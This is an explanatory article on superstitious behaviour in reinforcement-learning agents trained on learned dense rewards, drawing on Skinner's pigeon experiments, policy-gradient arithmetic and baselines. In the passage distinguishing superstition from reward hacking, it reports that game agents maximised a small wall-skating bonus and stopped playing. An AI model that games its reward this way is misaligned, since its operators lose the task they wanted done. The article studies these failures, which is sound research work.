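# Superstitious behaviour in agents trained on learned dense rewards

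## What superstitious behaviour and learned dense rewards are

In reinforcement learning, superstitious behaviour is behaviour that training by reward has strengthened even though it has no causal effect on the outcome of the task. The term comes from animal psychology. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner described hungry birds that began turning in circles or tossing their heads while food arrived on a timer, regardless of what they did. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), which describes training agents to play a video game, warns that agents are "susceptible to superstition" when they receive rewards and penalties for what other players did. The rewards in that game came from a few hand-written rules. Many agents now train on rewards produced by a trained model, and some of these models score the agent many times during a single task.

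A hypothetical warehouse robot turns a full circle on the spot before it reaches for each box. Nobody programmed the turn, which appeared during training. The robot delivers the boxes to the right place. Throughout training, a second piece of software, a learned progress score, used the camera images to score how much each step had advanced the job. Engineers use every part of this set-up in real systems.

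### How the robot learns

*Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes a loop in which an agent in some state chooses an action, then receives a new state and a number, the reward. The agent chooses according to its policy, which is usually a set of probabilities. With a shelf in front of it, the robot might reach for the box with probability 0.7, turn on the spot with probability 0.2, and do something else the rest of the time. Training changes these probabilities. The robot makes a batch of complete attempts at the task, called rollouts, and an update then makes some of the actions in them more likely and others less likely.

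The hard part is deciding which ones. Subramanian and colleagues compare it to cooking: the cook follows a whole recipe before tasting the dish, and if the dish is bad, still has to work out which step ruined it. This is the problem of credit assignment. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the general shape of the update that the popular methods share:

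change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(action | state)

Here π is the policy, and the last factor is the direction to adjust its parameters to make the action more likely in that state. Ψ measures how well things went. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. A single update includes no check on whether the action caused anything.

Lambert lists six forms that Ψ can take. The crudest is the total reward of the rollout. If the robot takes 60 actions and earns a reward of 1 because the box ends up in its crate, all 60 actions get the same credit, including the turn and the grasp. A better form counts only the reward that comes after an action, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. But the turn comes before the pick-up, so it still gets credit for it. Eligibility traces, an older method that Subramanian and colleagues also cover, give more credit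 to states close to the reward, which include the turn.

Most methods also subtract a baseline, which is roughly the reward the agent could have expected anyway. If the robot succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, a baseline of 0.9 turns each success into +0.1 and each failure into −0.9. These sum to zero over ten typical attempts, so in the long run the updates push an action unrelated to success up and down by equal amounts. Lambert shows that such a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The pushes may not cancel in a small batch, which is presumably why *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* used a larger batch to remedy superstition.

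A sparse reward comes only at the end, like the robot's 1 for putting a box in the crate. A dense reward comes at many steps. The robot's progress score, for example, might give 0.05 for driving up to the right shelf, 0.2 for closing the gripper on the box, and −0.3 for dropping it. A dense reward that designers add to the sparse one to guide learning is called a shaping reward. Dense rewards shorten the gap between a useful action and its credit, so the robot is rewarded for grasping the box before the box reaches the crate. They also create many more chances for an idle movement to coincide with a reward.

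### How a reward is learned

A hand-written rule can detect a box in a crate. It is much harder to write a rule for a clumsy grasp or a helpful answer, and there designers train a model to produce the number. The most common recipe starts from comparisons. People look at two attempts and say which is better, and the designers then fit a model whose scores agree with the verdicts as well as possible. The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model gives attempt A the score r(A) and attempt B the score r(B), then

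P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Each attempt by a robot is a sequence of steps. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual practice and scores the whole attempt by summing the rewards for its steps.

For example, the warehouse robot might lift a box cleanly in video clip A, where the step rewards add up to 3.0, and fumble it in clip B, where they add up to 2.0. The formula turns this difference of 1 into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, that a person prefers A. A difference of 2 would give 0.88. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The penalty for each verdict is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred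 B. A verdict for B will therefore make the fit push the two scores closer together or reverse them.

Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert points out, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. If every clip in the collection contains exactly one turn, any reward the model gives for turning cancels out of every comparison, and the verdicts can't determine what that reward should be. The verdicts also apply to whole clips, while the robot receives its reward step by step, so the fit has to divide each clip's total among its steps using only comparisons of whole clips. If turns are more common in the clips that people liked, for whatever reason, a positive reward for turning can improve the fit.

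A learned reward can also be trained on labels for individual steps of reasoning instead of comparisons. Language models that work through mathematics or code often train against a process reward model, which scores each step, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes where the step labels come from. In PRM800K, a well-known data set, people checked every step by hand. Other projects get the labels automatically, for instance from formal verification software, and several combine the two methods. Math-Shepherd, one of the automated projects, used the resulting scores as the reward for each step in reinforcement learning, which gave the policy something to learn from even when correct final answers were rare. The labels tend to be −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for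 a correct one. Lambert adds that they mark whether the step is correct, which is not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. A correct step that doesn't help solve the problem can therefore still receive +1.

Style and tone have no correct answer to check against, so a common solution is to prompt a language model to judge them. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. It instructs the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, and to ignore the answers' length and order. This suggests that length and order may sway such judges without those instructions. A style judge usually gives one score to a whole answer, so its reward is learned but not dense.

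The robot's reward comes from a type of model that estimates progress from camera images and a description of the goal. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models. Some judge a single image, while others judge a stretch of video or compare the scene before and after an action. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) makes this before-and-after comparison with a model that also sees images of the start and the goal, and predicts how far the step moved the task forward or back. It then converts the prediction into reward using a form of potential-based shaping, which is meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

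Many of these scorers need no human verdicts. Their designers train them on recordings of successful attempts, assuming that later images are closer to completion than earlier ones. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how far apart in time two video frames are, and use the prediction as the reward for each step. On ten simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, a policy trained this way came close to perfect success on nine, after 200,000 interactions per task. The learned reward also worked better than the dense reward that people had written by hand for those tasks.

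The method works, but it uses time order as a stand-in for progress. Suppose the operators who recorded the warehouse demonstrations always swung the robot round before a grasp, perhaps to keep a cable from tangling. The frames after the turn come later than the frames before it, so a scorer trained on time order will tend to treat the turn as progress. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that a reward may improve a policy without faithfully representing progress. A high success rate therefore does not prove that the score is right about each step.

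### Measuring whether the turn matters

Calling the turn useless requires a measure of usefulness. Psychologists who study how people judge cause and effect use contingency, written ΔP. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* defines it for actions as the probability of the outcome given the action, minus the probability of the outcome without the action:

ΔP = P(outcome | behaviour) − P(outcome | no behaviour)

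The contingency between an action and an outcome runs from +1, where the outcome follows the action and never occurs without it, to −1, where the action prevents the outcome. It resembles a correlation coefficient, but it applies to events that either happen or don't, and it measures only how the outcome depends on the action, not the reverse.

For the robot there is a snag straight away. It turns before every pick-up, so nobody has seen what happens when it does not turn, and the second term has no data behind it. The engineers have to create the missing cases by blocking the turn. Say they record 200 ordinary pick-ups, of which 181 succeed, and then 200 comparable ones with the turn blocked, of which 179 succeed. That gives

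ΔP = 181/200 − 179/200 = 0.905 − 0.895 = 0.01

With samples of this size, chance alone produces differences of about 0.03, so a difference of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. The success rate after a turn would have been misleading on its own, because a movement that precedes success nine times out of ten looks useful even if success is just as common without it.

Blocking the turn also keeps other factors from distorting ΔP. If the robot had sometimes skipped the turn on its own, the engineers could have computed ΔP from their ordinary logs. But if it had turned mainly in front of light boxes, ΔP would have been positive even if only the boxes' lightness affected the outcome. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* uses the standard reading, in which a potential cause with no real effect has a ΔP of zero. This reading holds when nothing else differs between cases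 with the potential cause and cases without it.

### The strict and the wide sense

The outcome in that calculation was a box in the crate, but the engineers could also have looked at the reward. Food is both the reward and the outcome for a hungry pigeon, but the two are separate for a machine with a learned reward. The robot's designers want delivered boxes (the task outcome), while the training process adds up progress scores. The turn might therefore raise the scores without affecting delivery.

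In the strict sense, a behaviour is superstitious if it affects neither the task outcome nor the reward. Blocking the robot's turn, for example, changes neither its deliveries nor its progress score. Skinner's pigeons are a similar case, since their food, as he put it, "would appear as often if the pigeon did nothing". A clock fed them whatever they did, an arrangement known as response-independent reward. But the robot's reward depends heavily on almost everything else it does, such as finding the shelf and gripping the box.

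In the wide sense, a behaviour is superstitious if it does nothing for the task but increases the learned reward. Blocking the robot's turn would lower its progress score but leave its deliveries unchanged. The turn is as useless for the task as the pigeon's, though it is not superstitious when measured by the reward, because the robot is doing exactly what its training rewards. Both senses are worth keeping because someone watching the robot in the warehouse cannot tell them apart, and because the fixes are likely to differ. If the reward favours the turn, there is no reason to expect more training on the same reward to remove it.

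*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real case of the wide sense. OpenAI's chat models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors, and the company traced part of the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets it audited, that signal on average scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI does not say how the signal computed its scores, though a judge model is the natural guess. The scores went to whole outputs, so this is an example of a misplaced reward for style, not of a dense reward.

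Older definitions of superstitious behaviour include its cause. *Behavior and illusions*, following the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, describes the behaviour as "accidentally correlated with reinforcement". This makes accident the explanation of every case by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. The strict and wide senses refer only to what the behaviour does and leave its cause open.

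Superstitious behaviour is easy to confuse with two related ideas. One is reward hacking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a behavioural strategy to maximise reward. It differs from strict superstition because it does earn reward, and its typical cases differ from superstition in the wide sense because the agent collects the reward instead of doing the task. For example, when the Roller Champions team added a tiny hand-written bonus, at most 0.003, for skating on the wall, the agents maximised the bonus and stopped playing the game. The line between reward hacking and the wide sense is blurry, since the warehouse robot still delivers its boxes, but its turn would become reward hacking if it grew long enough to hold up deliveries.

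Goal misgeneralisation is competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions. For example, a game agent learned to run right because its coin had always been there. This differs from superstition because running right did get the coin during training, whereas the turn never got the robot a box. Tien and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralisation, which assumes that the true reward was present throughout training, from failures of learned rewards, which can already be wrong before the agent starts training.

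### Four explanations

Researchers could tell at least four stories about how the robot came by its turn.

The first is chance. The robot happened to turn shortly before some rewards arrived, so the updates reinforced the turn along with everything else it had just done. The robot then turned more often, which gave the turn more chances to precede reward.

On the second account, the robot already tended to turn before it was trained on reward, perhaps because it had copied the turn from demonstrations or because of the way it moves, and the training only elicited this tendency.

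The third explanation is that the scorer wrongly gives a higher reward to a robot that turns, and the policy has learned that reward correctly.

The last possibility is that the turn is not useless. It may do something that nobody has measured, such as giving the camera a second view of the aisle, or turning may have been reasonable when the agent could not yet know whether it mattered.

These accounts can be true together. An agent might first make a turn by chance and then keep making it because the scorer happens to give it a high score. A blocked-turn test run today would detect only what maintains the turn.

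## The view that chance pairings with reward are enough

If chance explains the warehouse robot's turn, a second robot with the same reward might have ended up lifting its arm instead, or with no habit at all. The idea goes back to Skinner's experiments with pigeons, and the arithmetic of common training methods allows chance pairings with reward to produce habits in machines too.

### Eight hungry pigeons

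Skinner kept each pigeon at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds and took it away five seconds later. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these habits was noticeable before the feedings began.

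Skinner explained superstitious habits in pigeons with a feedback loop. A bird tends to repeat whatever movement it was making when the food hopper appeared. If food comes again soon, it is likely to arrive during the same movement and strengthen it further. Repetitions without food weaken the movement. A habit forms when the strengthening outpaces the weakening.

The loop should therefore depend on the interval between feedings, and Skinner gave two reasons why short intervals work better. A long interval leaves more time for unrewarded repetitions. The bird's behaviour also becomes more varied after a meal as it moves away from the hopper, so two feedings close together are more likely to follow the same behaviour. He found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so. An established habit could survive longer gaps, and one bird kept up a high rate when he stretched the interval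 to two minutes.

Skinner mechanically recorded the habit of only one bird, which he fed once a minute. The habit began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left, which a device under the bird's feet could register. When Skinner switched off the feeding clock, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit had nearly disappeared. The hopping returned when he restarted the clock. After he extinguished the hopping again and restarted the clock once more, the bird began walking about the cage instead and never resumed hopping.

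That last change is good evidence for the role of chance, though it comes from only one bird. The cage and schedule were the same as before, so a fixed reaction to regular food should presumably have produced the hop again. The gradual change in the movement also makes sense if the food strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing, because no particular form of the movement was necessary.

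Skinner acknowledged that the pairings are not entirely accidental if birds tend to do similar things 15 seconds after eating, because a clock that delivers food every 15 seconds then favours those behaviours. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study with closer observation and came to doubt that accidental reinforcement was the main cause.

The original evidence is also thin. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, point out that Skinner's descriptions were almost all anecdotal and that the hopping bird's record was the only quantitative data. Skinner stood by his observation. In a passage reproduced as the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, he wrote that he had repeated it many times, "often as a surefire lecture demonstration".

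Later experimenters used a test with a result that was easier to measure. They taught a pigeon to peck a disc for food, then gave it food whether it pecked or not. If accidental pairings are enough, the pecking should continue, since the bird will often be pecking when the food arrives. Cuellar (1972), in *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, describes one such experiment by Herrnstein and Morse. For nine sessions their pigeon earned food by pecking, at intervals of 11 seconds, and then it received food every 11 seconds without having to peck. Over 21 daily sessions its pecking declined only slightly. Cuellar also cites an experiment by Neuringer in which three rewarded pecks were enough to start a superstition, and one by Fenner in which a single peck was enough.

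Ingvarsson and Fernandez report, however, that in other experiments of this type pecking often fell, in many cases to nearly zero, even when the free food came at the same intervals as the earned food. Defenders of the chance account can say that the food was now strengthening some other movement, but then the account is hard to refute unless someone records the other movements. Accidental reinforcement can apparently keep a pigeon pecking for some time, but not reliably.

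### Chance pairings with a signal

In Skinner's first experiment, chance pairings with reward turned a movement into a habit. Morse and Skinner showed in 1957 that such pairings could also tie behaviour to a signal. As Cuellar describes it, they trained pigeons to peck an orange disc, with food available for a peck at irregular intervals averaging 30 minutes. Once an hour they lit the disc blue for four minutes. The blue light had nothing to do with the food, yet while it was on, the rate of pecking dropped to a low level in some cases and was consistently higher than usual in others. Morse and Skinner called the faster pecking a "positive sensory superstition", a phrase that appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41* (2024).

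This could happen because food is available every 30 minutes on average, so a four-minute light will coincide with it only about once in seven or eight appearances. From a small sample, a bird could reasonably learn to slow down after many blue periods without food, or to speed up after getting food in two of the first three.

Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons, a red light and food available about once a minute. Each bird pecked faster during the light at some times and slower at others. This difference was quite stable in one bird but reversed repeatedly in the other. Cuellar attributed the fast pecking to occasional runs of food during the light. He thought the slow pecking began as a reaction to the light and that accidental food then maintained it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez are more sceptical of such experiments, because lighting a disc before food arrives can make a pigeon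 peck without any accidental reinforcement of the pecking.

A policy's actions also depend on the state, so a trained robot could have a sensory superstition. It might turn only when a forklift is in view, because forklifts happened to be nearby during some successful attempts. An engineer who tested it in an empty aisle would not see the problem.

Animals also acquire useless movements when, like the robot, they have to earn their rewards. The pigeon in this literature most like the robot is probably one of Ferster and Skinner's, which Cuellar mentions. It had to peck a key for food, and came to peck the panel beside the key first. The extra pecks did nothing to earn food, but they regularly came just before the key peck that did. They lowered the bird's overall rate of pecking the key and persisted for a long time.

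### Superstition in people

Chance rewards produce superstitious behaviour less reliably in people. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 students, one at a time, in a booth with three levers and three coloured signals. They got a point on a counter every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, regardless of what they did. Ono did not ask them to do anything in particular. Most developed no consistent habit, but three developed persistent ones. One made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, another touched many things around the booth, and the third showed a bias that Ono classed as a sensory superstition.

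Three of Ono's 20 students is a far smaller proportion than six of Skinner's eight pigeons, but the comparison is not fair. Ono's intervals were two to four times as long as Skinner's 15 seconds, and a point on a counter probably matters less to a student than food does to a hungry pigeon.

When people do have to work for the reward, useless actions seem more common. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned rewards at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds, and pressing the other never earned anything. Most people pressed both. A press on the useless button often came shortly before a rewarded press, much as the robot's turn comes shortly before a pick-up. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that the presses on the useless button may have had another cause, since nobody showed that the rewards had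 strengthened them.

People also form their own theories about an experiment. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study by Aeschleman and colleagues in which some participants had to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although nothing they did affected it. Those who saw the word only every six minutes, or never, were more confident that they had found a way to control it than those who saw it often. Almost anything they tried would have seemed to work. But this measure reflects what people said they believed, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that people may invent a rule and then follow it, which is a different process from Skinner's loop.

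A more recent experiment suggests that people are fairly good at telling what they caused. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024) had 371 students click on a yellow circle and then gain ten points, lose ten points or see no change. The click triggered the event in half of the trials, and in the other half the event would have happened anyway. The students then said whether they had caused it. Their accuracy rose from chance to about 80% by halfway through the session. When they were wrong, they tended to say they had caused the event, especially after a gain. Gomes-Ng and colleagues note that pigeons in an earlier study by Killeen were also right about 80% of the time when reporting whether their own pecks had turned on a light.

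The simplest version of Skinner's account has difficulty with animals that can usually distinguish their own effects from coincidences. Such animals have some protection against accidental reinforcement, although a bias towards crediting their own actions would weaken it. *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement* reports a result that rewards cannot easily explain. In its experiment, an option became less likely to be rewarded after people chose it and more likely to be rewarded after they avoided it, yet people settled into a stable ranking of the options. A standard reinforcement learner, tuned to the task, did not reproduce this pattern.

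Theorists still build on the idea. Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, propose that the feeling of free will is itself a conditioned superstition. They report no new experiment to support this hypothesis.

### The same loop in a policy

The chance account is easier to check in a machine than in an animal because the policy-gradient update is simple enough that a reader can work through the loop on paper.

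Suppose the robot has only two options before each pick-up, "turn" and "no turn", and always receives a reward of 1. The turn is superstitious in the strict sense, since it changes neither the reward nor the delivery. The policy stores one number for each option, θ₁ for turning and θ₂ for not turning. The probability of turning depends on the difference between them, d = θ₁ − θ₂:

p = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

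This formula turned two clips' scores into a probability of preferring one of them. At d = 0, the robot turns half the time.

After each attempt, the update adds α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(action) to the two numbers, where α is the step size, r is the reward and b is the baseline. If the robot turned, the gradient is 1 − p for θ₁ and −(1 − p) for θ₂. If it did not turn, the gradient is −p for θ₁ and p for θ₂. The difference d therefore changes by

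- 2α(r − b)(1 − p) after a turn
- −2α(r − b)p after no turn

With a step size of 0.5, a reward of 1 and no baseline, these become simply 1 − p and −p. Suppose that the robot happens to turn in its first three attempts and not in the fourth:

| Attempt | Sampled action | Change in d | New d | New probability of turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | turn | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
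| 2 | turn | +0.38 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | turn | +0.29 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| 4 | no turn | −0.76 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

After three coincidences, the robot turns three times out of four instead of half the time. Each turn makes the next more likely, so the probability of three turns in a row is 0.50 × 0.62 × 0.71, or about 0.22, compared with 0.125 for three heads in a row from a fair coin. Skinner described the same loop, but the habits of his birds also weakened when repetitions went unrewarded, whereas this robot is always rewarded.

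The update is not biased towards turning. It moves d up by 1 − p with probability p, and down by p with probability 1 − p, so the average change is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

A policy can still move away from where it started when the average is zero, just as an unbiased random walk moves away from its starting point. A large group of robots would show no overall preference for turning, but some would turn most of the time and others hardly ever.

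The walk also slows near the extremes. When the robot turns 95% of the time, each turn adds only 0.05 to d. A missed turn subtracts 0.95 and lowers the probability to 0.88, but the robot misses only one turn in twenty. The walk can therefore stay near an extreme for a long time, and training may well end while it is there.

An exact baseline stops this. If b = 1, then r − b = 0 after every attempt, so neither action produces an update.

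When some deliveries fail, chance can still change how often the robot turns. Suppose again that nine in ten succeed, whether or not the robot turns, and that the baseline is 0.9. If the probability of turning starts at 0.50, a successful attempt with a turn now raises it only to 0.51, but a failed attempt without a turn raises it to 0.61. A robot could therefore begin to turn because it happened to drop a few boxes when it hadn't turned.

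### When the learner commits to the wrong action

The robot's two actions were equally good, but baselines can also make a learner commit to a worse action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the simplest case, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. These rewards were a fixed part of the problem, with no learned reward model.

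Suppose the baseline is −1. The bad action's reward of 0 is 1 above the baseline, so the update makes that action more likely. Trying the good action produces an even larger update, but the learner may stop trying it. A low baseline makes the learner repeat whatever it has sampled, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes it try something else.

They proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the learner has a positive probability of choosing the bad action forever. In simulations with a baseline of −1 and 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the share of runs that ended up on the bad action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

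A learner may repeat the bad action for ever, and so never correct itself, even if it always gives the good action some probability. The proof depends on how quickly that probability shrinks. If the chance of picking the bad action were 0.9 on every try, the chance of never picking anything else would fall to zero. But if it were 0.9 on the first try, 0.99 on the second, 0.999 on the third and so on, the chance of never picking anything else would stay near 0.89, however many tries there were.

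Chung and colleagues proved this for the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. In the robot example, the steps shrank as the turn became more likely. The natural variant's steps do not shrink to nothing, so the probability of the other action falls exponentially. With the ordinary policy gradient, that probability falls slowly enough that the learner eventually returns to the good action. In practice, however, Chung and colleagues found that the ordinary method could also stay stuck near the bad action for a long time.

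A baseline that isn't negative can also lead an agent to settle on a worse action. In another test, the three available actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the initial policy chose the best one with a probability of only about 0.006. Some runs settled on the action with reward 0.7, even with the baseline that minimised the noise in the updates. When Chung and colleagues raised that baseline by 0.5, the updates were noisier, but all 15 runs found the best action. Lowering it by 0.5 made the updates just as noisy, but runs could again get stuck on a worse action. This is a good reason not to judge a baseline only by how much noise it removes.

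They also tested agents in a small grid of four rooms, where goals in different rooms were worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the lowest baseline, agents settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines kept agents exploring for longer, and those agents generally earned more reward. The theory covers only repeated single choices, so this experiment is the main reason to think the effect extends to longer tasks.

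In Chung's examples the learner fails to find a better action, whereas a useless turn may be no worse than the alternative. But that should make the turn easier to acquire. The difference in reward in Chung's examples at least moves the learner towards the good action whenever it samples it. If turning doesn't reduce the robot's reward, there is no such difference to discourage it from turning.

### A walk to the corner

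The clearest example of this kind of habit in a trained agent comes from a video game called *Invest*. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on this and other small games that they had designed to mislead learners. The player collects coins and can hand some of them to three bankers. The green banker takes 3 points and pays back 5 after 30 time steps, the red one takes 7 and pays back 15 after 60, and the blue one takes 5 and pays back 10 after 90. Each banker disappears on receiving the money and returns with the payment. The reward was the game's own score, which came from hand-written rules, not a learned model.

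Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting points, for five million frames each. All five learned nearly the same routine. They collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to a far corner and waited there until the banker came back. Then they ran over, invested again and returned to the corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one.

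The walk has no effect on the payment, which arrives after 30 steps wherever the player stands. It also lowers the score, because an agent that waited beside the banker could reinvest sooner. Bontrager and colleagues assume that the agents had once wandered off after investing, received the payment in the corner, and learned to go there. The agents had to keep investing or the payments would stop, but there was little pressure to give up the walk.

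Chance pairings with reward could plausibly explain the habit, but nobody observed it forming. Whether an agent went to the top or bottom corner does look like chance. It doesn't look like chance that all five agents chose a far corner, since an accidental habit could have formed anywhere in the level. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the time it took to reach the corner matched the delay before the reward, and they suggest that the agents used the walk to predict when the reward would arrive. The length of the delay may therefore have determined how far the agents walked, and chance only which far corner they went to.

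The course of training supports this mixed explanation. At first the agents acted randomly, touched all three bankers by chance and scored fairly well. They then learned that touching a banker immediately lost them points, and they stopped investing, first with the blue banker, then the red, then the green. Investment with the green banker recovered only after the agents had found a way to predict its payment. If the walk provided that prediction, it may have helped the agents learn even though it did nothing to bring about the payment.

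Animals do similar things when they have to wait. Cuellar reviews experiments in which a response earned a reward only if the animal had held back for a set time, such as 20 seconds. Wilson and Keller found that animals filled the wait with routines that varied between animals and grew longer with the wait. A rat in another laboratory nibbled its tail. People in similar experiments pressed extra buttons. Gomes-Ng and colleagues also cite work by Rudski in which people's behaviour became more stereotyped as the delay before an outcome grew. Anything done during a long delay between the useful action and its reward is closer in time to the reward than the useful action is.

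The agents still played competently despite the habit. They averaged 69.6 points in *Invest*, and only one of six planning programs, which could simulate the game ahead of time, did better. The programs' averages ranged from 1.0 to 190.1. Someone looking only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Bontrager and colleagues trained their agents with A2C, an algorithm that also uses a baseline but trains a second network to estimate it. The estimate can be wrong, particularly early in training and when rewards come late. Real agents therefore have to learn the baseline, whereas the one that stopped the robot's turn from spreading was exact.

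### What the chance account recommends

If coincidence is the cause, a better baseline is one way to reduce its influence. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) examines the natural policy gradient, the method that got stuck in Chung's experiments. Without a baseline, it can settle permanently on a worse action when all rewards are positive. If the baseline is the current policy's average reward and the step size is suitable, the method is certain to reach the best action in the long run. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, which keeps the probability of the best action from vanishing.

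This theorem is less reassuring about the turn. Its guarantee on the speed of learning depends on the gap in reward between the best action and the next best, and is useless when that gap is zero. Although the theorem protects a learner against settling for a worse action, it gives no reason to expect the learner to treat two equally good actions equally.

Larger batches reduce the effect of chance on each update. In the robot example without a baseline, one attempt moved the probability of turning from 0.50 to either 0.62 or 0.38. If each update averages 100 attempts, turns and non-turns largely cancel, and a typical update moves the probability only to about 0.51 or 0.49. The policy then takes around 100 updates to drift as far as a single attempt could move it before. Larger batches therefore slow the drift but don't stop it, and engineers who also increase the step size lose some of this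 benefit.

The evidence for larger batches comes from practice. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, the hand-written rewards went to whole teams, so a player skating in the wrong direction could get credit for a team-mate's goal. The developers cite Bontrager's paper and used a larger batch, but they don't report comparing it with a smaller one.

The developers give more credit to masking, which they considered essential to overcoming superstition. Masking blocks the agents from choosing actions that cannot work at that moment, such as a move that is not yet available again. Without it, when the policy chooses an impossible action, the update makes that action more or less likely depending on the rewards that follow, even though the action did nothing. Before the developers added masking, training was unstable, and agents that received penalties eventually stopped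 performing any actions. Masking works only when the designers know in advance that an action is useless. Nobody could have masked the robot's turn without first suspecting that it was useless, and the robot needs to be able to turn anyway.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions, may suit the turn better. Chung and colleagues mention it as a way to stop a policy from committing too soon, with the drawback that the policy can then never settle completely on the best action. When two actions earn the same reward, only the bonus distinguishes between them, and it pushes the policy back towards choosing them equally often.

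The most direct remedy is better credit assignment. Catania and Cutts tested a simple form of this on people in their two-button experiment. They added a changeover delay, so that pressing the button that produced rewards could not earn one too soon after a press on the other. Presses on the unrewarded button were then no longer closely followed by rewards, and they disappeared. This result fits the chance account well, though Ingvarsson and Fernandez would add that the new rule may have changed behaviour in other ways.

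Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. A model may write a solution of 500 tokens (word fragments) and receive a single reward for the final answer. In the simplest set-up, every token gets the same credit, including those in a stock phrase that contributed nothing. Some of the useless reasoning that remains after training may have started this way.

Token-level credit would instead measure how much a phrase changed the chance of success. One way to estimate this is to have the model finish the solution 16 times from just before the phrase, without using it, and 16 times from just after it. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed in both cases, the phrase gets no credit, however many correct answers it has appeared in. This applies the ΔP calculation during training. Judging one phrase this way takes 32 extra attempts, and with so few, chance alone produces differences of about 0.15.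 Using a trained model to score each step takes less computation, but the credit is then only as accurate as that model, which may itself score stock phrases too highly.

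## The view that reward brings out habits the learner already had

If ten warehouse robots trained separately all turn before a pick-up, the cause is probably something they share, such as their starting policy, rather than chance. Perhaps the robots already turned now and then under that policy, and training on reward made the turn routine. This could happen even if the reward did not depend on the turn. The idea goes back to psychologists who repeated Skinner's pigeon experiment and found that the birds all did much the same thing.

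### Six pigeons, second by second

Staddon and Simmelhag used six pigeons, kept at 80% of their well-fed weight. Four got two seconds of grain 64 times a day, whatever they did. On a fixed schedule, the grain came every 12 seconds. On a variable schedule, it came every 8 seconds on average, with gaps of 3 to 21 seconds. The other two birds had to peck a lit key for their food, and two of the first four later switched to this arrangement.

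Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record 16 activities, such as preening, flapping or pecking the floor. The recordings showed what each bird did and how many seconds had passed since its last meal.

Each bird's behaviour split into two parts, which Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities and the terminal response. The interim activities came soon after eating, when the bird turned in quarter circles, flapped its wings, pecked the floor or stepped along the wall. These activities varied between birds, and food rarely came straight after them. The terminal response came later in the interval and usually continued until the food arrived. It began six to eight seconds after the last meal on the fixed schedule and about two seconds after it on the variable one.

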